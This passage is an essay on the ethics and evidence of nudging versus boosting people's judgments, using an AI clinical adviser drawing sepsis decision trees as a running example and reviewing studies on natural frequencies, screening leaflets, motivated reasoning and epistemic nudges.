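Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) tested a training course of this kind. In under two hours, participants learned to translate probabilities into counts using the steps in the sepsis example: start with 100 patients, split them by the base rate, split each group by its symptom rate, and compare the two groups that have the symptoms. Afterwards they were better at problems such as working out how likely someone with a positive test was to have the disease. Herzog and Hertwig report that participants' performance had not dropped three months later.

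This may last when so much schoolroom mathematics doesn't, and part of the reason seems to be that a tree is easier to reconstruct than a formula. In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio taught 113 students to solve a mammogram problem with Bayes' rule, a two-by-two table, a grid of cases or a tree of counts. Straight after the lesson, the four groups did equally well on new problems. A difference appeared only four weeks later, when the students who had learned the formula solved fewer problems than the others.

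Simple procedures have also worked well outside statistics. The small-business owners who learned to keep their money in two drawers improved far more than those who took a conventional accounting course. Another example is the rule of 72, which says that money growing at x percent a year doubles in roughly 72/x years. At 6 percent, savings double in about 12 years. Someone who has learned the rule can check a bank's promises in her head.

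Learning takes time, though. Two hours is not much for a skill that a doctor may use throughout her career, but she shouldn't spend them training while a patient with a high fever waits. The system should draw the tree now and offer the training later, or let her fill in some of the boxes when there is time, since a clinician who always receives the finished tree has little reason to learn how to draw one.

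### What remains when the help stops

In *Nudging and Boosting*, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff list the reversibility of effects as one of seven differences between nudges and boosts, and propose it as a test for telling them apart. An intervention was probably a nudge if its effect vanishes when someone removes it, and more likely a boost if the effect lasts. If the cake goes back to the front of the cafeteria, people will presumably eat cake again, but people who have learned to draw the tree can still draw it after the course ends.

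Evidence from energy use fits the first half of the test. *Improving hand hygiene in hospitals* (van Roekel, Reinhard and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2021) cites a study by Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers in which households received reports on their energy use. The reports changed behaviour, but the effect gradually wore off once the reports stopped.

The test has a well-known exception, because some nudges create habits. A driver who wants to avoid hitting cyclists with her car door can use the Dutch Reach, opening the door with the hand farther from it so that she turns and looks behind her. If she puts a small reminder on the handle, after a while she will do it without the reminder. Herzog and Hertwig class this as a boost, since she decides to learn it. But if a taxi company put the same reminder in all its cars without asking anyone, its drivers would form the habit just as easily. The effect would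 last after the reminders were removed, even though the company had only nudged them.

Inertia can also make a change in behavior last. The workers who dropped out of Save More Tomorrow kept their higher savings rates, though nothing suggests that they had become better at planning for retirement.

The test can also fail in the other direction, because some boosts stop working when the help goes away. The clinician's judgment may well revert once nobody draws trees for her. The phone app one sec makes users wait a few seconds before it opens an app they have chosen to use less. After six weeks, they opened those apps 57 percent less often. Deleting one sec removes the pause, but setting it up is self-nudging and so still counts as a boost. Herzog and Hertwig make a narrower and safer claim, applying the reversibility criterion only to long-term boosts and to nudges that aren't educative.

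Whether an effect lasts is an even weaker criterion for beliefs. A nudge such as the order of the food has to stay in place to keep working, but a belief can last by itself. In a randomised trial with patients taking opioids for chronic pain, some patients experienced the drugs' risks in an interactive simulation and others read a fact box. Nine months later, the patients who had used the simulation were more likely to have cut down or stopped. The simulation had taught them something true about a danger, but a false or slanted message could stay with them just as long. The women who heard in 1995 that their pill doubled the risk of thrombosis did not need daily reminders to stay afraid.

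So the fact that the clinician still believes the 47 percent a month later is no evidence that the system boosted her judgment. A better test is to give her a new case with different numbers and no assistance. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, and later Ruscio, tested their students this way, and anyone who wants to know whether an AI system has taught its users something would have to do the same.

### Nudges and boosts side by side

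Few experiments compare nudges with boosts directly. Van Roekel and colleagues ran one in the spring of 2019 in a Dutch hospital where nurses often didn't clean their hands when the protocol required it. Interviews suggested this was because nurses found the protocol long and burdensome and doubted that ignoring it did much harm. The researchers designed a nudge for the first problem and a boost for the second.

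In the nudge ward, posters with the slogan "in good hands" presented hand cleaning as a moment of care for the patient. In the boost ward, posters explained the risk in counts, such as that one patient in every 20 picks up an infection in hospital. A third ward got no posters. A researcher then watched nurses at work and recorded whether they cleaned their hands at each moment when they should have. She or he did this twice before the posters went up, once while they were up, and once about a week later, after they had come down. The following shares follow from the coefficients that van Roekel and colleagues publish:

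| | First round before | Second round before | With posters | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nudge ward** | 52% | 53% | 89% | 75% |
| **Boost ward** | 48% | 56% | 77% | 80% |
| **No posters** | 57% | 44% | 55% | 61% |

Compliance rose by 35.8 percentage points in the nudge ward and 21.4 points in the boost ward. After the posters came down, it fell by 13.9 points in the nudge ward and rose by a further 2.6 points in the boost ward. The reversibility criterion predicts this pattern, in which the nudge has a stronger effect at first but the boost's effect lasts longer.

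But the evidence is thin. The study covers only 348 observed moments in three wards, one for each condition, so anything else that changed in a ward during those weeks would look like an effect of its posters. The ward without posters improved by 17 points between the second round and the last. Compared with that ward, neither intervention had a statistically significant effect after the posters came down. The boost's lasting effect appears only when its ward is compared with its own past. The observer could also see which posters were on the wall. A poster about infection rates also isn't much of a boost. It may have reminded nurses of a risk they already knew about, as a nudge would, and van Roekel and colleagues admit that the two interventions overlapped in practice.

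Other comparisons had different results. Van Roekel and colleagues mention a flood insurance experiment by Bradt (2019) in which the boost did worse than the nudge. In *What works best in promoting climate citizenship*, Banerjee, Galizzi and colleagues (2022) tested several ways to get people to choose more climate-friendly meals. Their 3,074 British participants ordered from a hypothetical food delivery service. Some received a standard nudge, either a label or a default order they could opt out of. Others received either a boost or a "think". *Think before you nudge*, an article about the experiment, describes a "think" as a prompt to deliberate with others.

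The remaining method was a nudge plus, which combines a nudge with a prompt to reflect on it. The researchers asked people whether they would pledge to eat more sustainably before setting the greenest meal as the default. Every method made people more willing to choose climate-friendly food, but the nudge plus had the largest effect. *Sustainable dietary choices improved by reflection before a nudge* (2023), the published version of the study, suggests that asking people to think first need not weaken a nudge, at least when they are stating what they intend to order from a hypothetical service. A pledge gives people a say in the goal but doesn't make them better at judging which meal has the smaller footprint.

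These trials also measure success in a way that favours nudges. The measure is how many people did what the researchers hoped, such as cleaning their hands, ordering the greener meal or buying flood insurance. This makes sense for hand hygiene, where the nurses and the hospital want the same thing, but it is less clear for flood insurance. A homeowner who comes to understand her risk better may reasonably decide she doesn't need the policy, and her decision will count as a failure of the boost. To compare nudges and boosts fairly on questions of fact, researchers would also have to measure how accurate people's judgments were, and whether they stayed accurate when the adviser was wrong.

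### A clear tree with the wrong numbers

A boost makes it easier to reason from the numbers someone supplies, but the conclusion can be no better than those numbers. Suppose the AI system uses numbers from a research study instead of the clinic's own records. Researchers often recruit equal numbers of patients with and without a condition to test how well symptoms distinguish the two groups, in this case 100 people with sepsis and 100 without. Eighty of the people with sepsis have the symptoms, as do ten of those without. The system draws a tree showing that 80 of the 90 patients with the symptoms had sepsis, or 89 percent.

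Every number in that tree is a correct count of real patients. But the researchers decided in advance how many people with sepsis to include, so half of the people in the study have it, compared with one in ten at the clinic. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage don't count figures from such samples as natural frequencies, but the tree doesn't show how the patients were sampled.

The answer changes a great deal with the base rate, even if the symptoms are exactly as informative as before:

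| Base rate of sepsis | With sepsis and symptoms, per 1,000 patients | With symptoms but no sepsis, per 1,000 patients | Chance that a patient with the symptoms has sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

An adviser who wanted the clinician to reach a particular conclusion could choose records that support it, perhaps without inventing anything. Records from last winter may have a higher base rate than records from the whole year, and patients over 70 may have a higher one than all walk-in patients. Choosing between them isn't always dishonest, because if the man with the fever is 80, the records of older patients are probably the better guide. The clinician needs to know which patients the system counted and why.

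The convenience of counts makes this harder to notice. According to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, someone with the right two counts can safely ignore the base rate, but she should not ignore it when she has reason to doubt the person who did the counting. If the system gives her only "eight of the 17 patients with these symptoms had sepsis", she cannot see the base rate. The full tree at least shows "10 of 100" near the top, which she can compare with what she knows about her clinic.

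Herzog and Hertwig argue that once a long-term boost has taught people to convert statistics for themselves, they no longer need a benevolent designer to present the information well. The trained clinician can undo a misleading format and redraw the tree with a different base rate to see how much the result depends on it. But she still needs a source for the base rate. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's course taught people to translate the numbers in a problem, and in a written exercise those numbers are assumed to be correct.

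People can also learn the separate skill of checking a source. Professional fact-checkers practise what researchers call lateral reading. On an unfamiliar website, they spend little time studying the content and instead search for what others say about whoever runs it. A clinician could check her AI system in a similar way, by looking for a figure it gives her in a source it didn't supply.

She would need to do this even for errors that look small. If the system told her that half of all walk-in patients had sepsis, she would know from experience that this was absurd. But she could hardly tell from memory whether the true figure was 10 or 20 percent, and that difference would move her estimate for this patient from 47 to 67 percent. Somebody would have to count the cases in last year's records to find the mistake.

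## Whether the difference between nudging and boosting carries moral weight

Most clinicians would probably prefer an AI system that shows them a decision tree to one that fills in "sepsis unlikely" for them, even if both led them to the same belief. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff support that preference by arguing that nudges may violate transparency and autonomy (a person's ability to run her life by her own judgment), whereas boosts are "necessarily transparent" and need her cooperation. If they are right, a designer could judge whether an influence is legitimate largely by asking whether it is a nudge or a boost.

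Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff argue that boosts require cooperation. A course in drawing trees does nothing for someone who ignores it, so a boost works only on a person who knows about it and takes part. She also has to decide that the skill is worth having, so boosting leaves room for her own judgment in a way that a default relying on inertia does not. They add that taking part is evidence of what a person wants. Someone who signs up for a course on saving presumably wants to save, whereas someone who stays in a default pension plan may want to save too or may never have read the letter about it.

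The claim compares long-term boosts, such as training courses, only with nudges that don't educate, such as pension defaults. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also accept that a compulsory boost, for example in a school curriculum, would restrict the pupils' autonomy. This weakens their claim more than they suggest. A pupil who has to attend a statistics lesson may learn as much as a volunteer does, so an intervention can build competence in people who had no chance to decline it.

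### The charge of circularity

Sims and Müller (2018), in *Nudge Versus Boost*, argue that we can't conclude that a policy is permissible just because it is a boost. They accept that nudges and boosts may well differ, but think every way of distinguishing them either fails to produce the moral difference or circularly builds it into the definition of a boost. Similarly, a company that defined a "fair contract" as one that customers understand could truthfully announce that customers understand all its fair contracts, but this wouldn't help a customer decide whether to sign the contract in front of her.

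*Is boost the new nudge?*, Mapping Ignorance's summary of the paper, illustrates the problem with natural frequencies. Suppose a laboratory starts printing the meaning of its test results as counts instead of percentages. Doctors who read the reports will reason better on average, and supporters of boosting consider this a standard example of a boost. But the laboratory didn't ask the doctors, and they only have to read reports they would have read anyway. It has changed the setting in which they judge, much as a cafeteria director does when she moves the fruit. If a boost requires cooperation, the new reports are not a boost, and the supporters lose their best-known example. If it doesn't, some boosts work without cooperation, and the moral claim is false for those.

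Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2015), in *Nudge Versus Boost*, accept that changing the format of a statistic is a way of framing it, and framing is a textbook nudge. In Thaler and Sunstein's example, a government tells households that they will lose $350 a year if they don't conserve energy, because this works better than telling them they will save $350 if they do. The two messages describe the same money, just as "1 percent" and "10 of every 1,000" describe the same risk. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig answer that the designer of a boost chooses the frame that helps people understand. That matters, but it concerns the designer's purpose, not the technique. A drug company might print "10 of every 1,000" because it sold more pills, and its customers would reason just as well with it.

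Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff can avoid the dilemma because they restrict their claim. They agree that short-term boosts, such as a clearer format, largely overlap with Sunstein's educative nudges, since both are local fixes that require a little motivation and skill. They also quote Sunstein as saying that "some of the best nudges are boosts". The moral advantage then belongs only to long-term boosts. This position is consistent, but the advantage doesn't extend to most of what an adviser does. When the AI system draws the tree for one patient, it gives the clinician a short-term boost, so its makers can't defend it by saying that boosts are transparent by nature.

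Sunstein sees little to disagree about. Replying to Gigerenzer, he suggests that education might itself count as a nudge, since it steers people while leaving them free. He also suspects that a believer in good heuristics would reject few of the nudges that governments have actually adopted. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff see a difference in ambition, because a person who can convert statistics into a clearer form herself is protected even where no government has required a clear label. This is a good reason to teach the skill, but it doesn't show that a clear label wrongs anyone.

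### Arguing from clear cases

One way to avoid the circularity is to start from clear cases of nudges and boosts, such as pension defaults and statistics courses, and look for a feature of boosts that protects them from the moral objections to nudging. The obvious candidate is that boosts need people's cooperation. Sims and Müller's counterexample is abstinence-only sex education, which teaches pupils to avoid sex. The course serves aims that most pupils share, avoiding infection and unwanted pregnancy. It needs their attention, and they can act differently afterwards. Yet if it doesn't properly teach the other ways of avoiding infection and pregnancy, it is not transparent, because pupils can cooperate fully without knowing what the teacher has left out.

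Supporters of boosting could reply that such a course is no boost, because it doesn't improve a pupil's competence to choose. That is plausible, but they can only say so after finding that what the course teaches is one-sided. They have then judged the course on its content, and calling it a boost or not adds nothing to that judgment. The clinician is in the pupil's position when the AI system builds its tree from a study in which half the patients had sepsis, because she can follow every step and still not know what is wrong with the tree.

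People can also cooperate with a nudge. Behavioral Scientist's *The Real Opportunities for Empowering People through Behavioral Science* points out that people may choose a nudge for themselves, carefully and with full information, while a policymaker may decide on a boost without asking them. In *The ethics of boost*, Bovens (2025) gives the example of a man who wants to eat better and can ask his wife, who plans the meals, to nudge him towards healthy food. Herzog and Hertwig count hiding one's own chocolate as a boost, and it is hard to see what the man would lose morally by asking his wife to hide it for him.

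Bovens thinks an elected government may nudge on the same grounds, provided its nudges are transparent and easy to resist. That is a much bigger step, because the husband agreed and the people who voted against the government did not. An adviser with a single user is in a position closer to the wife's. A clinician could ask the AI system to fill in its estimate by default on busy nights, and she would then have authorised the nudge and known about it.

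### Arguing from causes

Nudges and boosts might instead differ in how they work on the mind. Mapping Ignorance lists three such differences, but Sims and Müller reject all of them as a basis for moral conclusions.

The most ambitious proposal distinguishes nudges from boosts by the theory of mind behind each. Nudging relies on Kahneman's picture, in which fast, intuitive thinking has fixed biases, whereas boosting assumes that people's ways of thinking can change. But these are rival theories about the same people. Someone who thinks biases can change should regard nudges as a kind of short-term boost, and someone who thinks they can't should regard boosts as educative nudges. Each side therefore recognizes only one kind of intervention and thinks the other side has misdescribed it.

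Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig note that advocates of nudging and boosting may recommend the same default but disagree about why it works. Thaler and Sunstein point to inertia, while researchers on simple heuristics think people often read a default as a recommendation and learn from it. Two clinicians could both leave a default of "sepsis unlikely" in place, one because she takes it as the opinion of a system that has seen the records, the other because she is too tired to change it. The designer has informed the first and taken advantage of the second, and may not know which one is using the form.

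Another proposal is that nudges target behaviour and boosts target competence. Sims and Müller find no clear way to separate these targets. If a decision tree changes what a clinician writes in a patient's record by improving her reasoning about it, the tree targets both.

The remaining proposal is the reversibility criterion, but whether an effect lasts has no bearing on whether the person agreed to it.

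The causal difference between nudges and boosts is more useful for predicting what will work than for making moral judgments. In *Toward a Framework for Selecting Behavioural Policies*, Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Feufel (2018) distinguish the two by how they work, to judge which is more likely to succeed in a given situation. For instance, a decision tree won't help a clinician who has no time to read it.

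### The label as evidence

Sims and Müller refute the claim that boosts are *necessarily* transparent, but not the weaker claim that boosts are usually more open than nudges. Most training courses are public and voluntary, while people often don't notice defaults, so learning that something is a boost should make a reasonable person a little less suspicious. Like the fever in the sepsis case, the label is evidence that shifts the odds, but it doesn't replace examining the intervention itself.

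The choice between the two can also be evidence of the designer's motives. *Nudge versus Boost* (2020), an economic model, considers policymakers whose goals may differ from the public's and who can permanently remove, at no cost, the bias that makes their nudge work. A policymaker in that position who leaves the bias in place and uses it owes people an explanation. Drawing a tree takes an AI system almost no effort, so whoever designs the system to rely on a clinician's misunderstanding owes an explanation too.

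The strongest critics of nudging still have to examine individual nudges. Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, argues that even the best nudges are in tension with autonomy, but he accepts that this alone doesn't show which of them are wrong. Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*, reports that philosophers largely agree that an action can count as manipulative if it subverts a person's capacity for rational deliberation. By that standard, a reminder about a doctor's appointment is not manipulative even though it teaches nothing, whereas it is manipulative to knowingly build a decision tree from data on the wrong patients and present it as a boost.

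### The breast-screening graphic

Bovens's *The ethics of boost* responds to *Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025). Bovens thinks academics invent labels such as "nudge" and "boost" for marketing, much as the word "glamping" drew people to luxury campsites, and that fitting one of these labels does not make a policy better. Hertwig and his co-authors replied that labels also inform policymakers about the values and assumptions that come with an approach.

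Their sharper disagreement is about a graphic on breast-cancer screening, drawn by Mike Pearson and presented by the statistician David Spiegelhalter. It shows what happens to 200 women with screening and to 200 without it:

| Out of 200 women | With screening | Without screening |
|---|---|---|
| Die of breast cancer | 3 | 4 |
| Have treatment for breast cancer and survive | 12 | 8 |
| Have a harmless breast cancer and never find out | 0 | 3 |

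Screening saves one life, and three women are treated for a cancer that would never have threatened them. A woman who recovers after screening and treatment will tend to think that screening saved her, but the picture shows that 11 of the 12 women in her position would have survived without screening.

Bovens reports that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) declined to publish the graphic, and he wonders whether it feared that the picture would put women off. Its leaflet does give the main counts in words: one life saved and three women treated needlessly for every 200. Over a year this comes to 1,300 lives and 4,000 needless treatments. Bovens insists that a health service must tell the truth, but he points out that it has two aims in deciding how to tell it, to help people understand and to reduce deaths. When these aims conflict, he suggests, it may be right to "boost a bit less to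 save a few more lives".

The conflict is a real possibility. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig cite a 1998 experiment by Diana Sarfati and colleagues, who asked people whether they would take a cancer test. When the researchers said the test cut the chance of dying from the cancer by around a third, 80 percent said they probably would. When they said it cut the chance from around 3 in 1,000 to around 2 in 1,000, only 53 percent did. Both descriptions gave the same benefit, though the experiment measured stated intentions, not appointments.

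On the NHS figures, if one in 20 of the women who now go for screening stayed at home after seeing the graphic, about 65 more women would die each year and about 200 would avoid unnecessary treatment. This assumes that the women who stayed at home faced the average risk. Bovens's suggestion makes sense only if the 65 deaths clearly matter more than the 200 treatments.

Hertwig and his co-authors replied that the graphic leaves out false positives, the healthy women whom screening wrongly flags for possible cancer, and the worry and medical harm that follow. This is a fair criticism of the graphic but a weak reply to Bovens. Including false positives would give women another reason to skip screening, which would worsen the conflict he describes.

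Their other reply is stronger. They argue that nobody should make this trade-off on the women's behalf, whether a medical industry with its own interests or well-meaning designers who don't know how much women's preferences differ. One woman may accept a risk of needless surgery for a slightly better chance of survival, and another may not. Since the case for screening is that it benefits the women who have it, a woman who understands the figures and declines hasn't obviously made a mistake. Their reply would be less convincing for vaccination against an infectious disease, because someone who stays unvaccinated also puts other people at risk.

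Bovens is right that every leaflet has to leave something out, because readers have limited patience. Each omission should be judged by the reason for it. A health service could openly say that it dropped a picture because readers found it confusing, but it could hardly admit publicly that it dropped one because readers understood it and stayed away. By the publicity principle, the second reason is unacceptable even if the decision saves lives.

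### An adviser with no action to recommend

A health service wants women to come for screening. Suppose instead that a woman asks an AI system how much screening would lower her risk of dying from breast cancer, and the system's only aim is to leave her with an accurate belief. Much of Bovens's objection then no longer applies, because the system has no target, such as lives saved, to weigh against her understanding. If it tells her that screening cuts deaths by 20 percent and she concludes that screening would save 20 women in every 100, it has failed to achieve its aim.

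A common objection to nudging is also weaker on questions of fact. Rizzo and Whitman, who criticise paternalism based on behavioural research, argue that policymakers never know enough about what is good for people to justify correcting their choices. Grüne-Yanoff (2021), in *Boosts*, replies that boosts can succeed without that knowledge. This is a real advantage when the question is how much to save or what to eat. But the number of lives that screening saves doesn't depend on what anyone prefers, so the advantage is much smaller there.

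Natural frequencies also become easier to judge. Researchers can test whether people who read counts give better estimates than people who read percentages, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage did, without deciding whether a count is a nudge or a boost. This test doesn't separate the two messages about the $350, since neither gives a household a more accurate idea of the sum. But for natural frequencies, the accuracy of people's estimates settles the matter whichever label applies, which supports Sims and Müller.

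The problem of the sex education course remains, because a woman could learn exactly how many deaths screening prevents and never hear that it also leads to needless treatment. Every belief the AI adviser gave her would be accurate, but she would still be badly placed to decide. The adviser has to know something about what matters to her to choose which facts to include, although unlike a leaflet writer, it can ask her.

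Bovens's conflict also takes another form, because an adviser can often get more people to believe a truth than to understand it. Most people still fail problems like the sepsis one when given counts, but far more might answer correctly if someone they trusted told them the answer.

Invented numbers can show what is at stake. Suppose that 100 clinicians consult an AI system about each case. When it nudges them, 80 accept its estimate, whether it is right or wrong. When it shows its working instead, 50 accept a right estimate but only 10 accept a wrong one, because the others notice the mistake or remain unconvinced. On average, this many clinicians per case would accept a true or a false estimate:

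| | Nudge: true | Nudge: false | Working shown: true | Working shown: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System right in 90% of cases** | 72 | 8 | 45 | 1 |
| **System right in 60% of cases** | 48 | 32 | 30 | 4 |

If a false belief does as much harm as a true one does good, nudging is better than showing the working when the system is right in 90 percent of cases (72 − 8 = 64, against 45 − 1 = 44) and worse when it is right in 60 percent (16 against 26). The two methods break even at 70 percent. If a false belief does ten times as much harm as a true one does good, showing the working is better even at 90 percent.

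So someone who cares only about how many people hold true beliefs can't rule out nudging by a reliable adviser, and AI systems are becoming more reliable. But the comparison depends on knowing how often the system is right, and the nudge doesn't give the clinician that information. She would leave "sepsis unlikely" in place just as readily if the system were right in 60 percent of cases as in 90. Seeing its record on earlier patients would give her a good reason to accept its estimate and make the nudge much less necessary.

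## When people resist the evidence, and whether beliefs may be nudged

In that invented comparison, half of the clinicians rejected a correct estimate even after the AI system had shown its working. Some would have failed to follow the tree, and a clearer explanation might have persuaded them. Others would have understood every step and still rejected the estimate. For example, a clinician who has just told a family that the patient had sepsis has a reason to hope that the estimate is wrong.

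Boosts are weak when people resist the evidence, because a boost requires motivation as well as ability. Someone who doesn't want the answer can decline a lesson in statistics, since boosts are by definition optional. She could also accept the lesson and use it to look for mistakes only in results she dislikes. If most people did that, teaching them statistics could make them harder to convince.

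### Does numerical skill make people more stubborn?

Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this worry in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They gave 1,111 American adults a table of invented results and asked what the results meant. Some participants saw a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the cream** | 223 | 75 |
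| **Did not use it** | 107 | 21 |

The rash got better in 223 of the 298 people who used the cream, or 75 percent, and in 107 of the 128 who didn't, or 84 percent. The cream looks effective because the group that used it and got better is by far the largest. Most participants missed that the people who used the cream did worse, but those who had scored well on a test of numerical skill were more likely to spot it.

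Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from a study of cities, some of which had banned carrying concealed handguns in public. The columns now showed how many cities had seen crime fall or rise. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of these participants, so that the correct answer supported the ban in one version and counted against it in the other. Participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the highly numerate.

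Kahan and his colleagues thought that people used their skill with numbers selectively. The tempting answer is wrong in every version of the table. When that answer is that bans fail, a supporter of gun control will look again, and if she is good with numbers she will find the mistake. She has no reason to look again when the answer is that bans work. On this account, a clinician who had learned to draw trees would draw one mainly when she disliked the AI system's estimate.

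Later studies suggest that this is too pessimistic about skill. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication, in which they set their hypothesis and analysis before collecting data, and did not reproduce the extra polarisation among the numerate. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) report that they did not find it in a large random sample of Americans either. Matthew Nurse and Will Grant did find the original pattern in a study of climate change, so the question isn't fully settled, but the largest and most careful tests are evidence against the pattern.

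The simpler finding, that people read data better when it suits them, has held up in most of these studies. This need not be wholly irrational, since someone with good reasons to think that bans work should look harder at a table that suggests otherwise, just as a clinician should look harder at a blood result that doesn't fit the patient. It becomes a problem when the clinician never looks hard at the results that do fit. So teaching statistics probably doesn't make people more stubborn, but there is little sign that it makes them more willing to consider unwelcome evidence.

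### How often corrections backfire

A more alarming possibility is the backfire effect, in which evidence against a belief strengthens it. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published an experiment in which participants read a mock news article. It quoted President Bush implying that Saddam Hussein had possessed weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded Iraq. Some versions added that an official report had found no stockpiles and no active weapons programme. Conservatives who read this correction believed more strongly that Iraq had possessed the weapons than conservatives who didn't read it.

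Corrections have rarely proved to backfire, so the risk of backfire gives an adviser little reason to avoid stating unwelcome facts plainly or to look for something subtler. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter report five experiments with more than 10,000 participants and 52 issues, chosen as divisive topics on which backfire should occur. They found no correction that backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, though often not far.

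The smaller movement is a problem in itself, and psychologists have known part of its cause for decades. In a 1979 experiment, people with strong views on capital punishment read two equally strong sets of evidence, one suggesting that executions deter crime and the other that they don't. Both sides came away more convinced of what they already thought. They had noticed the flaws only in the evidence they disliked.

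An adviser therefore has little reason to fear that telling people an unwelcome truth will do harm, though she can expect it to change their beliefs less than it should.

### Choosing who delivers the news

In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2017) proposes countering some of people's resistance to evidence with "nudges to reason", which change their minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. He treated the backfire effect as well documented, as was common at the time, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

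Levy's main example is the choice of messenger. Nyhan and Reifler found that corrections of myths about President Obama's policies worked on conservatives when a conservative think tank supplied them and a conservative channel reported them. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found that people on both sides believed a correction of a myth about Obama's health care law when it came from a Republican, who had a political interest in letting the myth stand. Levy recommends a messenger whom the audience trusts, or one who would rather the correction weren't true, and the same person often fits both descriptions.

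A critic could say that choosing a trusted messenger exploits a bias, because evidence has the same weight whoever reports it. Levy replies that every claim reaches people from some source, and they will react to that source whether or not anybody has planned it. His second answer, which he thinks is stronger, is that people can't check most of what they need to know, so they have to judge informants by cues such as past accuracy and goodwill. Even young children are reluctant to believe someone who has been wrong before. These cues usually point towards the truth, and Levy concludes that the mental processes that respond to them are part of reasoning, even though they are fast and unconscious. On this view, choosing a trusted messenger appeals to a person's reason, much as offering her an argument does.

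Levy limits the claim to processes that regularly support good judgment. Evolution may also have left people with alarms that go off far too often, because a false alarm once did much less harm than a missed danger. A nudge that set off such an alarm might lead someone to a true belief, but he doesn't defend it on these grounds.

I find this convincing for the choice of messenger. If a doctor known for being quick to diagnose sepsis says that this patient probably doesn't have it, the clinician has learned something about the patient.

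### Whether every nudge gives a reason

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), Levy went further and argued that well-designed nudges in general work by giving people reasons. He treats a default as a recommendation, much as the researchers on simple heuristics do, and calls it implicit testimony. If he is right, the usual complaint that nudges bypass reasoning is mistaken, and refusing to nudge people may deprive them of good reasons.

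In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann accepts this account of some nudges but not of most. He focuses on "brute" nudges, which act only on fast, automatic processes. Many people keep a default because changing it takes effort, not because they take it as a recommendation. Framing a choice as a loss works through loss aversion, which gives people no information about the choice.

Levy pointed out that agreement among one's peers is often excellent evidence. Grundmann (2021), replying to his critics in an article also called *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, agreed that it can be but doubted that people treat it as evidence. He cited Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length. When the experimenter's confederates gave an obviously wrong answer, participants went along with it 37 percent of the time, even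 though the lines were in plain view. He also mentioned a coffee machine with an honesty box, where more people paid after someone put up a large picture of watching eyes, although nobody could have thought the picture was actually watching.

His best argument is that if a default worked only as a recommendation, it should work about as well as an explicit one. Politicians and doctors have spent years asking people to become organ donors, but switching the default registers far more of them. So the default's extra effect probably doesn't come from giving people a reason.

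Piedrahita and Vermaire (2025), in *Nudging for judging that p*, turn this into a definition. In their account, one person nudges another towards a belief if three conditions hold:

1. She makes the belief more likely by changing the other person's circumstances.
2. She leaves the other person able to revise the belief in the light of evidence, which rules out brainwashing.
3. The strength of the reasons she gives does not explain the effect.

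The third condition matters most. If a man holds up his new phone and his friend comes to believe that he has one, her belief is as automatic as any reaction to a cafeteria shelf. But he hasn't nudged her, because seeing a phone is ample reason to believe in it. Campaigners who hire a beloved actor to read their advertisement, by contrast, are nudging. They do give viewers a reason to believe it, since a decent man might refuse to read out lies, but the reason is weak and they hope for an effect out of all proportion to it.

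This definition seems to me the most useful for thinking about an AI adviser, because it doesn't depend on how fast the clinician thinks. The system's remark that most of her colleagues accepted its estimates last month is some evidence. The system has informed her if she treats the remark as slight support, but has mostly nudged her if the remark settles the matter.

### Whether a nudged belief can be knowledge

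Grundmann argues that a nudge can give someone knowledge even if it gives her no reasons. In his example, John, the charismatic leader of a political party, commits a murder, and a court convicts him on overwhelming evidence. His followers refuse to believe he is guilty. Alicia, who runs the court's public relations, presents the trial so that John seems shifty and unpleasant, and picks photographs that make him look ugly. Most of the followers change their minds, including Mia, who had the evidence all along but ignored it. She now believes that John is guilty because she no longer likes him.

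It sounds odd to say that Mia knows he is guilty. Grundmann's defence relies on a theory that identifies knowledge with safe belief. A belief is safe if the method that produced it could not easily have produced a false one. Whether Mia's belief is safe depends on how we describe her method. If it is "believing what unflattering photographs suggest", it is unsafe, because people also use unflattering photographs against the innocent. If it is "letting Alicia steer me", it may be safe, provided that Alicia knows the facts, wants Mia to believe the truth, and nudges her systematically and effectively.

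He thinks the second description is legitimate, because the reliability of a method can depend on things outside a person's head. Someone who reads the time from a working clock knows what time it is, but someone who does the same with a stopped clock that happens to show the right time doesn't.

Matheson and Joly Chock (2021), whose reply has the same title again, object on several grounds:

- It is unclear which method has to be reliable. It could be Alicia's nudging in general, her nudging of beliefs, or her use of ugly photographs, and she may be good at one and bad at another.
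- On Grundmann's theory, Mia would know that John was guilty even if she had never seen any evidence against him.
- If the photographs had persuaded Mia and hardly anyone else, Alicia's method would have been ineffective and Mia would have known nothing. But other people's stubbornness seems irrelevant to what Mia knows.

They offer a more favorable account of nudged knowledge. Perhaps the evidence had brought Mia most of the way to her belief, and the nudge only removed a bias that was holding her back. Her belief would then rest largely on the evidence.

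Grundmann agrees that this could happen but denies that it happened to Mia. He says the photographs would have convinced her just as well if she had had no evidence of John's guilt. This answers his critics, but it also makes it harder to accept that she knows John is guilty. Piedrahita and Vermaire develop this objection with the example of a juror who convicts a defendant out of racial prejudice, which a skilful prosecutor has stirred up. Suppose the defendant is guilty and this prosecutor only ever makes racist appeals against guilty people. The method is reliable, but the juror still doesn't know that the defendant is guilty.

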